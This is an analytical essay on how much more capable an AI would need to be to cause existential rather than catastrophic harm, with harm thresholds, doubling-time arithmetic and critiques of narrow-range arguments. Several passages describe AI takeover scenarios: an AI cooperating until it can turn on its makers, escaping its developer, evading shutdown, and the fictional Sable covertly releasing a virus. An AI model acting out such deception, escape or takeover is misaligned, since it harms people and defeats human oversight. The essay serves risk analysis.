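# The Capability Range Between Catastrophic and Existential AI Harm

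## The question and the levels of harm it compares

The capability range between catastrophic and existential AI harm is the gap between the capability an AI would need to cause a disaster that humanity recovers from and the capability it would need to end humanity or permanently end its control over the future. For example, how much more capable would an AI that could kill a thousand people have to be to kill a million, or everyone? If it would have to be far more capable, the world would probably experience a lesser AI disaster first and have time to act on it. If it would have to be only slightly more capable, the first disaster might come too late for people to act on it, or there might be no lesser disaster at all.

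Each of the two levels is a harm threshold, meaning the lowest AI capability at which a given harm becomes feasible for a stated route, actor and state of defences. Measuring the distance between two thresholds requires defining the harms first, because people use the same words for very different harms. "Catastrophic" can mean 51 people injured under a California statute and ten million dead in an academic chapter.

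### From a thousand deaths to eight billion

An event that kills a thousand people and one that kills everyone alive, a little over eight billion people, differ by nearly seven orders of magnitude. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed almost 3,000 people, and the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 killed around 230,000. The World Health Organization put excess deaths from the Covid-19 pandemic at about 15 million for 2020 and 2021, and a common estimate for the influenza of 1918 is 50 million. The Second World War killed more people than any other single event in recorded history, except perhaps the Black Death. Its toll was some 70 to 85 million, which would be about one per cent of the world's population today.

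These numbers measure deaths, not how difficult it would be to cause them. People dispute whether each further tenfold increase in deaths requires a similar gain in capability. The scale is also misleading near the top, where an event that killed 99 per cent of humanity would sit almost level with extinction even though some 80 million people would survive.

### Catastrophe, extinction and loss of control

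Catastrophic harm ranges from thousands to hundreds of millions of deaths, provided humanity can recover. The top of that range is about 100,000 times the bottom, so the claim that AI could "cause a catastrophe" means little without an estimated death toll.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) finds only one author who restricts the term to extinction, but notes that two other works describe this narrow usage as more common. Wider definitions include the collapse of civilisation, a permanent and drastic reduction in humanity's potential, or suffering on an astronomical scale.

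Vold and Harris also describe how the philosopher Nick Bostrom separates existential risks from other global catastrophic risks by scope (how many people are affected, counting future generations) and severity (how badly they are affected). An existential catastrophe is at the far end of both. Today's nuclear arsenals, for example, could kill on an unprecedented scale, yet experts think their use would be relatively unlikely to cause human extinction. The explosions would be unlikely to kill everyone directly, so the survivors would have to die over the following years from uninhabitable land and a shortage of essentials.

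Loss of control is a state in which humans can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that hold power, whether or not anyone has died. It becomes an existential catastrophe if it is permanent. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* contains a weaker definition, which requires only that humans cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a particular model, so a single escaped model could meet it while every government stayed in charge.

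Humanity could lose control without going extinct. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, the researcher Kaj Sotala describes a way this could happen without anyone having to die. Companies, governments and individuals hand one function after another to AI systems, which are profitable and good at giving people nice things. Gradually the systems come to make all the decisions. People know the arrangement is risky, but by then too much depends on it.

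Extinction without loss of control is also conceivable. For example, a group that wants everyone dead could direct an AI to design a set of pathogens, and the AI could do so without ever escaping or disobeying.

A more capable AI would not necessarily kill more people. In the LessWrong discussion of *On the Adolescence of Technology*, one commenter argued that AIs that took over before becoming superintelligent (far better than humans at nearly everything) would be less able to be careful about the outcome. In the commenter's view, humans would be permanently disempowered either way, but mass death or extinction would be more likely than under a smarter system with the same values. This is conjecture, but it is a good reason not to treat extinction as simply the final stage of a process that begins with loss of control.

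### Where different bodies draw the line

Legislators have set a low threshold for catastrophic harm. California enacted SB 53, its law on the most advanced ("frontier") AI models, in September 2025. The text in AGORA, a public archive of AI policy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute materially, in one incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over a billion dollars of property damage. An earlier draft set the figure at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

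New York's RAISE Act originally had a category of "critical harm" that started at 100 people killed or seriously injured, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version on 27 March 2026 (AI Law Wiki, *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*, 2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's definition almost word for word.

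OpenAI uses two thresholds for harm. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities, covers "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet its legal duties, starts at more than 50 deaths. The company acknowledges that its definitions may differ between the two documents. The higher threshold may change, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework.

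Academic writers and forecasters set much higher thresholds. Sotala counts a risk as catastrophic if it might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale and cause ten million or more deaths, a figure from Bostrom and Milan Ćirković's 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Forecasting tournaments have often defined a catastrophe as the death of a tenth of humanity within a few years.

| Source of the cut-off | Human harm that meets it | Distance below the death of everyone, in factors of ten |
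|---|---|---|
| SB 53 in AGORA; RAISE Act, New York State Senate | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | About 8 |
| *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI | More than 50 deaths | About 8 |
| *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI | Thousands killed or gravely injured | 6 to 7 |
| Sotala, after Bostrom and Ćirković | Ten million deaths | About 3 |
| Forecasting tournaments | A tenth of humanity, some 800 million deaths | 1 |

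The legal thresholds can be met with fewer deaths than their figures suggest, because serious injuries also count. Property damage alone can also meet them, so a cyberattack that destroyed a billion dollars' worth of property could qualify even if it hurt nobody.

The larger difficulty is that the legal and company definitions set a minimum level of harm but no maximum, so an incident that injures 51 people falls in the same class as one that kills everybody. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an earlier version of the company's rules, expressly includes existential risk in catastrophic risk. The 2025 version has tiers, "High" and "Critical", but these sort models by what they can do. The largest death toll attached to either tier is "millions of deaths", from a new biological agent as lethal and as easily transmitted as the worst on the US government's list. Someone who learns that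 a model has reached "Critical" still doesn't know how much more capable it would have to become to threaten everyone.

### Harm by misuse and harm by an AI acting on its own

Misuse is harm that a person causes with the help of an AI system. An AI can also cause harm without a person directing it to. California's legislators named both in the findings of SB 53, as "malicious uses and malfunctions". The law's list of dangerous conduct covers both, including expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits with no meaningful human oversight; and a model's evasion of its developer's or user's control.

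OpenAI's thresholds make the same division. A model reaches the Critical level in biology if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. It also reaches that level if it can complete the full cycle of engineering or synthesizing a biological threat without human intervention once somebody connects it to tools and equipment.

A terrorist already has a motive, can do the physical work himself and may have a laboratory, so an AI helping him has to supply only what he lacks. An AI acting alone has to supply or acquire everything. This is one reason warnings about misuse can involve very large death tolls without any assumption about AI takeover. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written that "AI-driven terrorism could kill millions through the misuse of biology", as quoted in Futurism's *In Excelsis AI*.

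The difference between the capability needed for a terrorist's pandemic and the capability needed for an AI takeover is therefore not the range, because the two cases differ in actor and route as well as in death toll.

Some cases fit neither side neatly. Sotala points out that criminals or terrorists might deliberately release an AI, which could then pursue its own aims. Vold and Harris add structural risk, in which AI raises the danger by changing the political or military setting. An arms race between states could raise the danger in this way even if nothing malfunctioned and no criminals were involved.

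### Warning shots

A warning shot is an event short of existential catastrophe that gives people evidence of the greater danger. It doesn't have to kill anyone. In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei concedes that the incident did little tangible damage but still treats it as evidence, because more capable systems that behaved the same way could do far greater harm.

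A high death toll does not guarantee that the public learns the right lesson. If a terrorist used an AI to start a pandemic that killed a million people, the public would learn a great deal about pandemics and terrorists but might learn very little about whether AI systems can escape human control.

### How the question arose

Vold and Harris trace the worry that machines will take over to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 and to Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected intelligent machines eventually to "take control". The modern vocabulary comes largely from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines a decisive strategic advantage as a superiority, technological and otherwise, sufficient for "complete world domination". (Vold and Harris use the phrase for something weaker, an ability well above human level in some relevant field.) In the scenario that made the term famous, an AI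 cooperates until it holds such an advantage and only then turns against its makers. The scenario includes no lesser disaster, because an AI that expects to win outright has no reason to strike early.

In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Sotala (2019) argued that it is unwise to look only at this case. An AI would not have to surpass humans at everything, and might need only one "crucial capability", such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation, at a high enough level. In his summary of the chapter, Sotala suggested asking how high that level would have to be for the AI to be dangerous, where the meaning of "dangerous" can vary with the seriousness of the risk. This is very nearly the question of the capability range. He also observed that for some disasters the answer is already "human level", since whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start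 a world war without superhuman intelligence.

He coined the term "major strategic advantage" for the lower level, meaning enough superiority to pose a catastrophic risk to society, and he set the threshold for catastrophe at ten million deaths. One of his scenarios shows how an AI might reach this level but go no further. Many developers build AI systems, none of them enormously capable, and each system reasons that a stronger rival may soon act first. The systems defect despite poor odds, and some do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

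Sotala thought such an outcome could also make an existential one more likely. It could throw institutions into disorder and make long-term planning harder, and the next AI project to go out of control might then do more damage. His term also leaves out some very serious harms. An AI that could kill at most 100,000 people has neither a major nor a decisive advantage, though killing that many would be one of the deadliest disasters of the century.

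By 2026 the heads of the leading companies were arguing over what to do about this in practice. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up", and favours checkpoints where developers must show evidence of safety before going further. On 30 November OpenAI proposed that developers prove they have adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026). Under both proposals, developers would act on what their systems can do, before any harm occurs.

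The alternative is to wait for a disaster that shows restraint is necessary, and there are serious reasons to wait. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so slowing it down would also harm people. He has also warned that an overreaction to bioterrorism could lead to a surveillance state. Whether people would recognise a warning and act on it is a separate question.

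### What each answer would change

If the range is wide, governments can rely on learning from accidents, and the American state laws already support this. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York. Officials must publish annual summaries of these incidents from 2027 in California and from 2028 in New York. Such rules are most useful when harmful events get larger over time and the early ones are survivable. A wide range would also strengthen the case for spending on pandemic preparedness and cyberdefence, since pandemics and cyberattacks are the disasters the world would face first.

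If the range is narrow, the safeguards against the worst outcome have to be in place before the first large disaster. The closest existing example is the rule OpenAI adopted in 2025 for models at the Critical level, which requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, even if no one has died. The rule is hard to keep, because the company would lose revenue and fall behind its rivals without a visible catastrophe to justify halting.

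Whether the range is wide or narrow, the appropriate policy also depends on how quickly developers cross it. A wide range that they cross in a few months would call for much the same policy as a narrow one.

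## How to measure the range, in capability and in time

Let T(D) be the harm threshold for killing at least D people, and let T(existential) be the lower of the thresholds for extinction and for permanent loss of control. For a smaller catastrophe with a death toll of D, the capability range is T(existential) − T(D).

With everything else fixed, T(D) cannot fall as D grows, because an AI that can kill at least a million people can also kill at least a thousand. People disagree about how steeply it rises. Loss of control doesn't have to follow this order. If taking permanent control required less capability than killing a hundred million people, the range between those two harms would be negative, and loss of control could happen without a disaster of that size coming first.

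A harm threshold is the point at which a harm becomes feasible, so "feasible" also has to be defined as a probability of success. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, an essay by a social scientist, criticises Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares for dividing history into a time before AI can kill everyone and a time after, when any attempt would succeed. The reviewer expects a large range in between, where an AI might win or lose, since even vastly stronger sides sometimes lose wars. A low probability can be enough if there are many attempts. A hundred independent attempts with a 1 per cent chance each give a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. Both thresholds should use the same probability, or the measured range will partly reflect the difference in probabilities.

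### Several ranges, which can move while AI stands still

T depends on the route to the harm, who acts, their access and resources, and the defences they face. A pandemic, a cyberattack on a power grid, a war and a political takeover call for different abilities. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, splits each route into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For a biological weapon, the hazard is a model's skill in biology (which is also useful in medicine), the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin notes that most writing on AI and extinction is vague and rarely gives a step-by-step path from current systems to catastrophe. Without those steps, it is hard to tell which ability an AI still lacks or how far away the threshold is.

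Sotala thinks a dangerous AI would need to excel only in the crucial capabilities, those that its route to causing harm requires, and that these could appear anywhere between narrow AI and superintelligence. This is his answer to the common objection that worrying about superintelligence is confused because intelligence has many dimensions. In an example from the semi-outsider review, an AI with roughly human ability overall but superhuman hacking skills might fake an attack on a country's radar warning systems and trigger a nuclear war. Its average score across many tests would reveal little of this danger.

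Conversely, a system could be very good at designing pathogens and still be unable to harm anyone with them if it had neither a laboratory nor a human accomplice with one.

Resources also lower the threshold. An AI that had escaped from its developers would have to find money and computers, whereas one that a company had put in charge would already have the company's. An AI might not even need a formal position. Sotala imagines one that only gives advice, but whose advice has never been wrong, so nobody wants to risk their job by going against it.

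Access differs between actors too. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, proposes giving only vetted users access to dangerous models and limiting how many people can reach the files that make up a model. A terrorist who can't steal a model has to use what companies release, while an AI acting on its own inside a developer could be the newest model there. A model can remain unreleased for months after it is trained. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an Anthropic model that finished training in July 2026 and was still unreleased in early November.

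Defences can move a threshold without any change in AI. Sotala points out that the level of biowarfare capability that would pose a major risk depends on how well the world can defend itself. Shah and colleagues suggest using AI to strengthen these defences, for example by rapidly patching weaknesses in critical infrastructure, so that attackers who get access to a dangerous model still can't cause severe harm.

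Better defences can also narrow the range. Suppose that killing a million people with a pandemic requires an AI that can do tasks that take a human expert 100 hours, and that killing everyone requires one that can do tasks of 6,400 hours, about three years of full-time work. The second threshold is 64 times the first. Governments then stockpile masks and speed up vaccine production, which raises the lower threshold to 800 hours. The upper threshold doesn't change, because anyone able to plan an extinction would already have planned around masks and vaccines, so it is now only 8 times the lower one. The world is safer, but if the lesser disaster does happen, AI will be closer to being able to kill everyone when it does. Well-stocked refuges on remote islands would instead widen the range by raising the upper threshold.

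### What an AI can do, would do and has done

A harm threshold describes what an AI can do. Whether the AI or its user would do it depends on their goals and on what they expect to happen. The deaths so far show only whether anyone has done it, so a low death toll doesn't show that an AI can't do it. Nuclear-armed states, for example, have been able to kill tens of millions of people for decades, but nobody has killed anyone in a nuclear attack since 1945.

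The absence of an AI-assisted pandemic could likewise mean that AI systems can't provide enough help, that nobody with the motive has had access to the right model, or that someone tried and failed. Developers can test the first possibility by trying to misuse their own models in harmless imitations of an attack. If they fail, they have some reason to think outsiders would fail too. Shah and colleagues call this argument naive on its own, partly because a real attacker may put in much more effort than the testers.

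Testing what an AI would do is harder than testing what it can do, because an AI that expected to become stronger might have an incentive to wait before acting. An AI can cross a threshold without anyone noticing, so the public may get no warning until somebody acts.

### From capability to months of warning

Converting a capability range into time requires a scale for capability and a rate of progress along it. The most widely used scale comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives time horizons of 4 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 35 months, with a doubling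 time of slightly less than five months.

METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, just over four months, on its newer set of tasks and at 165 days on its older set. Its earlier estimate was seven months, according to the essay *METR Time Horizons*. The essay predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, would by then take up a sizeable share of computing budgets.

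This example is illustrative, because nobody has measured the harm thresholds in hours of work or any other unit. A 64-fold gap is six doublings, and an 8-fold gap is three. Six doublings take 24 months if each takes four months, and 42 months if each takes seven. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 20 per cent less time than the one before, all six take about 15 months.

People would not have all of that time to prevent the worst outcome, because they must first detect the disaster, attribute it and respond. Suppose it takes one month to recognise an outbreak as an attack, three more to establish that AI played a part, and eight more for governments to agree on restrictions and enforce them. These steps would use up 12 months of the available time.

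| Time per doubling | 64-fold gap | Left after a 12-month response | 8-fold gap | Left after a 12-month response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven months | 42 months | 30 months | 21 months | 9 months |
| Four months | 24 months | 12 months | 12 months | None |
| Four months at first, each later doubling 20% shorter | About 15 months | About 3 months | About 10 months | About 2 months too late |

A short doubling time can reduce warning time as much as a narrow range does. Crossing the 8-fold gap with seven-month doublings takes longer than crossing the 64-fold gap with doubling times that keep shrinking.

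The table assumes that the lesser disaster happens on the day it becomes feasible. If nobody attempts it for six months, the warning time is six months shorter. A temporary halt to AI development right after the disaster would lengthen the warning time, giving investigators longer to work, provided every leading developer joined in.

Equal multiples may also not be equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For an AI, difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but elsewhere it rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Thresholds of 100 or 6,400 hours would lie well above the 2-to-30-minute range, which is some support for treating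 doublings at that scale as equally hard. But this means extrapolating to tasks far longer than most that METR has tested.

### How self-improvement could shorten the time

If AI speeds up AI research, the doubling time will shrink. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes this process, called recursive self-improvement. A developer hands much of its coding and experimentation to its AI, so the next model arrives sooner. That model does a larger share of the work, and the one after it arrives sooner still. Each round leaves less time to check that a new model is safe before it starts helping to build its successor.

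A range could therefore be wide in capability and short in time. Shah and colleagues rely on the same distinction. They assume that general capabilities won't jump suddenly as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort increase gradually. They don't assume that capabilities will increase slowly over time, because automated research could increase those inputs very quickly. AI systems would then still pass through every level between catastrophic and existential capability, but people might have only a few weeks at each one.

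If the doubling times in the example kept shrinking at the same rate forever, they would add up to 4 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 20 months, so even an infinitely wide range would take no more than 20 months to cross. In any real process, something such as a shortage of chips or the time that experiments take would eventually slow progress. But if nothing did so within the first six or seven doublings, the width of the range would matter very little.

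### Evidence of acceleration in 2026

The most detailed evidence that this has begun comes from Anthropic. METR's staff examined the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI.

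Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate also varies with the method, from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* finds the conclusion unsurprising but concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The case for a lasting acceleration therefore depends heavily on models the public hasn't seen.

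If the doubling time for time horizons fell once, from four months to two, and stayed there, AI systems would cross the 64-fold gap in 12 months instead of 24. That is faster than in the example with shrinking doublings. This is a rough translation because Anthropic's index and METR's time horizon are different scales.

Whether the acceleration will compound is less clear. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much help Anthropic's researchers must be getting. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Capability grows through more training compute and better algorithms. If compute grows at its old rate, doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Discovering better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments doesn't speed up, labour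 has to increase by the square of the algorithmic speedup, which is four to nine times.

Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because the easiest discoveries come first. Anthropic's employees put their own speed-up at about 12 times on average, but METR treats those informal Slack polls as very weak evidence. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In her model, it might not compound, because as discoveries get harder, AI's help must keep growing just to maintain the doubled pace, and must grow even faster for progress to accelerate further. METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it has no confidence in that finding.

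In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own employees' use of AI, he calculates that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. Extrapolations from benchmarks give task lengths 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's.

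A constant shortfall of this kind would postpone both disasters without changing the time between them. If AI systems are 33 times worse at real tasks than the benchmarks imply, they will reach both thresholds about five doublings later. Naam's stronger evidence is that the length of real tasks OpenAI's models could handle grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the time between the disasters will be longer too.

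He also disputes the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. He says part of it was Anthropic catching up with its rivals, and he cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the rest. This makes the 80 per cent figure look less secure, though it doesn't directly contradict METR, which ruled out only training compute.

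On this evidence, Anthropic's progress on easily checked tasks has probably accelerated, and AI is probably part of the reason. Nobody has shown that the acceleration compounds, or that it extends to everything a mass killing would require. METR's November 2026 update includes tasks that depend more on judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

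METR's original tasks differ from a real attack in other ways. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that a computer scores them, no other agents are involved, and few penalise mistakes or limit resources. An attacker would face police and security teams, and one mistake could expose the whole plan. The four-month doubling time is therefore more plausible for hacking, where a program can often check whether a break-in worked, than for a political takeover.

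### The trouble with measuring the strongest models

The scale also works worst for the most capable models, which matter most here. METR finds a model's limit by giving it some tasks it can do and some it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could not set a firm upper limit on its ability. Lee reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours and quotes David Rein of METR calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

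METR has since added longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes capabilities as getting harder to measure. The uncertainty, from 5 to 66 hours, spans a factor of 13, or nearly four doublings. At four months per doubling, that is about 15 months of progress, more than the 12 months it would take to cross the whole 8-fold gap in the example.

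## Arguments that the range is narrow

People who think the range is narrow usually have in mind an AI that acts on its own. The best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence developed with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Their writings contain one explicit argument for a narrow range and the basis for two more.

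### Harm does not grow in proportion to capability

In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI "a tenth of the way to superintelligence" does not destroy a tenth of the planet. They compare it to primates a tenth of the way to becoming hominids, which did not travel a tenth of the distance to the Moon. As an argument for a narrow range, this becomes:

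1. The harm an AI can do is not proportional to its capability. Far below superintelligence it can do very little, and at superintelligence it can kill everyone.
2. An AI acting alone therefore can't cause even a modest catastrophe until it is close to superintelligence.
3. So the harm thresholds for a modest catastrophe and for extinction are close together.

The first premise is hard to dispute, but the second doesn't follow from it. Harm can be far from proportional to capability and still become serious at low levels of capability. Suppose an AI of capability *c* could kill 8 billion × *c*^*k* people, where *c* = 1 is the level needed to kill everyone. If *k* is 1, harm is proportional to capability. The larger *k* is, the more the harm is concentrated near *c* = 1.

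| *k* | Deaths possible at a tenth of the extinction level | Gain in capability from 1,000 deaths to extinction | Gain from a million deaths to extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 million | 8 million-fold | 8,000-fold |
| 3 | 8 million | 200-fold | 20-fold |
| 6 | 8,000 | 14-fold | 4.5-fold |
| 20 | None | 2.2-fold | 1.6-fold |

The formula is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real curve. But when *k* is 6, an AI with a tenth of the capability needed to cause extinction comes nowhere near destroying a tenth of the planet, as Yudkowsky and Soares say, and it could still kill more than twice as many people as the attacks of 11 September. To kill everyone, it would have to become ten times as capable, which is a little over three doublings, or about 13 months if each takes four months. The curve resembles a sharp threshold only when *k* is very large, and the comparison with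 primates fits a *k* of 6 as well as a *k* of 20.

The history of spaceflight partly supports Yudkowsky and Soares. Before December 1968, no human had been more than about 1,400 kilometres above the Earth, less than half a per cent of the distance to the Moon. Then the crew of Apollo 8 flew to the Moon. They could go so much farther because a rocket needs a change in speed of roughly 9.4 kilometres per second to reach an orbit 200 kilometres up, and only about 3 more to reach the Moon, so increasing the change in speed by about a third takes it nearly 2,000 times as far.

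However, rockets killed people long before they could reach orbit or the Moon. Germany's V-2, which was too weak to reach orbit, killed thousands in 1944 and 1945, about 25 years before the Moon landing. An engineer who looked only at distance travelled would have seen a sudden jump in the 1960s and missed these earlier deaths. Similarly, the width of the range depends on when an AI could first kill a thousand people, which we can't infer from the distance primates travelled.

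Yudkowsky once made a related prediction, that AI would spend almost no time between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, her review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for Asterisk magazine, replies that "we've had plenty of time in the intermediate zone". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI security and considers Yudkowsky's view understandable at the time but "quite wrong". Mowshowitz thinks the prediction was more right than wrong, because AI will probably spend years rather than decades in that range.

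This evidence is about general ability, and dangerous abilities could develop differently. Still, it counts against a very sharp threshold.

Yudkowsky and Soares are less certain on this point than the title of their book suggests. In the supplement they write that there "might just not be" clearly alarming behaviour from AIs too weak to be dangerous, and that it is hard to predict whether major warning events will occur. They are more confident that nobody knows where the threshold for superintelligence lies. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, written by a social scientist, finds that claim persuasive. This uncertainty is a good reason for caution, because developers could cross the threshold by accident, but it doesn't show that the threshold is close to the level at which AI could cause a catastrophe.

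### Weapons that spread by themselves

A bomb kills the people near it, so killing a thousand times as many takes more bombs or a much bigger one. A contagious disease has no such limit. The argument is:

1. Some means of harm copy themselves. Infected people infect others, and infected computers infect other computers, without further work by the attacker.
2. An attacker who can start such a process and have it kill thousands needs little extra skill for it to kill millions.
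3. So the thresholds for killing thousands and for killing millions are close together, and the threshold for extinction may not be far above them.

If every case leads to two more, the tenth round of infection produces about a thousand new cases and the twentieth about a million. By the thirty-third, the number would exceed the world's population, and the attacker would need no more skill than for the first round.

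Yudkowsky gives an extreme version of this argument in a list of reasons for pessimism that MIRI has published. He imagines microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread around the world unnoticed and kill everybody at once. He offers this as a lower bound on what a sufficiently powerful AI could do, and expects that losing a conflict with one would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling dead "within the same second".

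The second premise is the weak point, because many things that spread soon stop. SARS killed 774 people in 2002 and 2003 before health authorities contained it. A related virus caused Covid-19, which killed millions. Both viruses could copy themselves, but they differed in how well they spread and how well people could contain them. An attacker who wanted to kill millions would have to produce something that kept spreading despite the response, which could take much more skill than starting a small outbreak.

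Self-copying software needs a further step to kill anyone. In 2017 the WannaCry worm infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including some in British hospitals. The worm disrupted medical care, but investigators did not confirm any deaths from it. A security researcher stopped most of its spread by registering a web address that the worm tried to contact.

The argument is strongest for an attacker who already has a pathogen that can spread faster than responders can contain it. Thousands of deaths would then be an early stage of an outbreak that goes on to kill millions. There may be no separate, smaller disaster to learn from, and any warning would have to come in the first weeks of the outbreak.

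The argument is much weaker for the last survivors, because a disease spreads more slowly as it runs out of people to infect. In the standard epidemic model, if each carrier at first infects three others, the disease dies out with about 6 per cent of the population never infected, even if nobody takes precautions. In a world of eight billion, that is nearly 500 million people, and some of those infected would survive too. The model also assumes that people mix at random, so it doesn't account for people who live in isolation.

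*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates the steps an argument for extinction needs: the harm must spread widely, efforts to stop it must fail, and people must then be unable to survive and recover. Evidence for one step does not establish the others. Self-copying makes the spread easier to explain, but doesn't explain why every quarantine would fail or why no isolated group would survive.

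Yudkowsky's imagined machines are an answer to this, because they don't rely on one person infecting another and they strike all at once, leaving nobody time to respond. But no such machines exist, and inventing them would probably take a far more capable AI than one that could help start a pandemic. If killing everyone requires such technology, the upper threshold is very high and the lower one is unchanged, so the example supports a wide range.

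### Obstacles that large and total attacks share

The shared-obstacles argument concerns everything an attacker needs besides a weapon:

1. An AI that sets out to kill millions without human help must get access to money, computers and equipment. It must also hide its preparations, keep operating for months and prevent people from shutting it down.
2. An AI that sets out to kill everyone, or to take permanent control, faces largely the same obstacles.
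3. So an AI that can do the first can nearly do the second.

Yudkowsky comes close to this in the list on MIRI's website. He claims that a sufficiently intelligent system with even a modest way of influencing the outside world could gain overwhelming power and stop depending on human infrastructure without much difficulty. One of his examples is an AI that gets onto the internet without permission and uses computers it hacks to build something smarter than itself. If he is right, the main obstacle for an AI is getting out, and one that did so would soon be able to gain that power and independence.

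Killing everyone involves an obstacle that killing millions doesn't. An AI runs on chips that wear out, in data centres that need electricity and repairs. If it killed the people who supply and maintain these before it had machines to replace them, it would soon stop running.

Yudkowsky and Soares built this obstacle into the story in the middle of their book, which Scott Alexander retells in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. An AI named Sable escapes from its developer and acquires money, computers and laboratories. It doesn't release a plague that kills everyone, because it could not survive without people to maintain the data centres. Instead it releases a virus that causes what seems like a light cold, then cancer a month later. Humanity gives Sable huge amounts of computing power to look for cures, and puts barely monitored AI to work across the economy to replace lost labour. Sable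 gets rid of humans only when it has enough robots, or good enough technology, to manage without them.

Even in the story, an AI can cause mass death well before it can kill everyone without harming its own interests. The people in the story live through a catastrophe first, but it doesn't serve as a warning because they don't know that an AI caused it.

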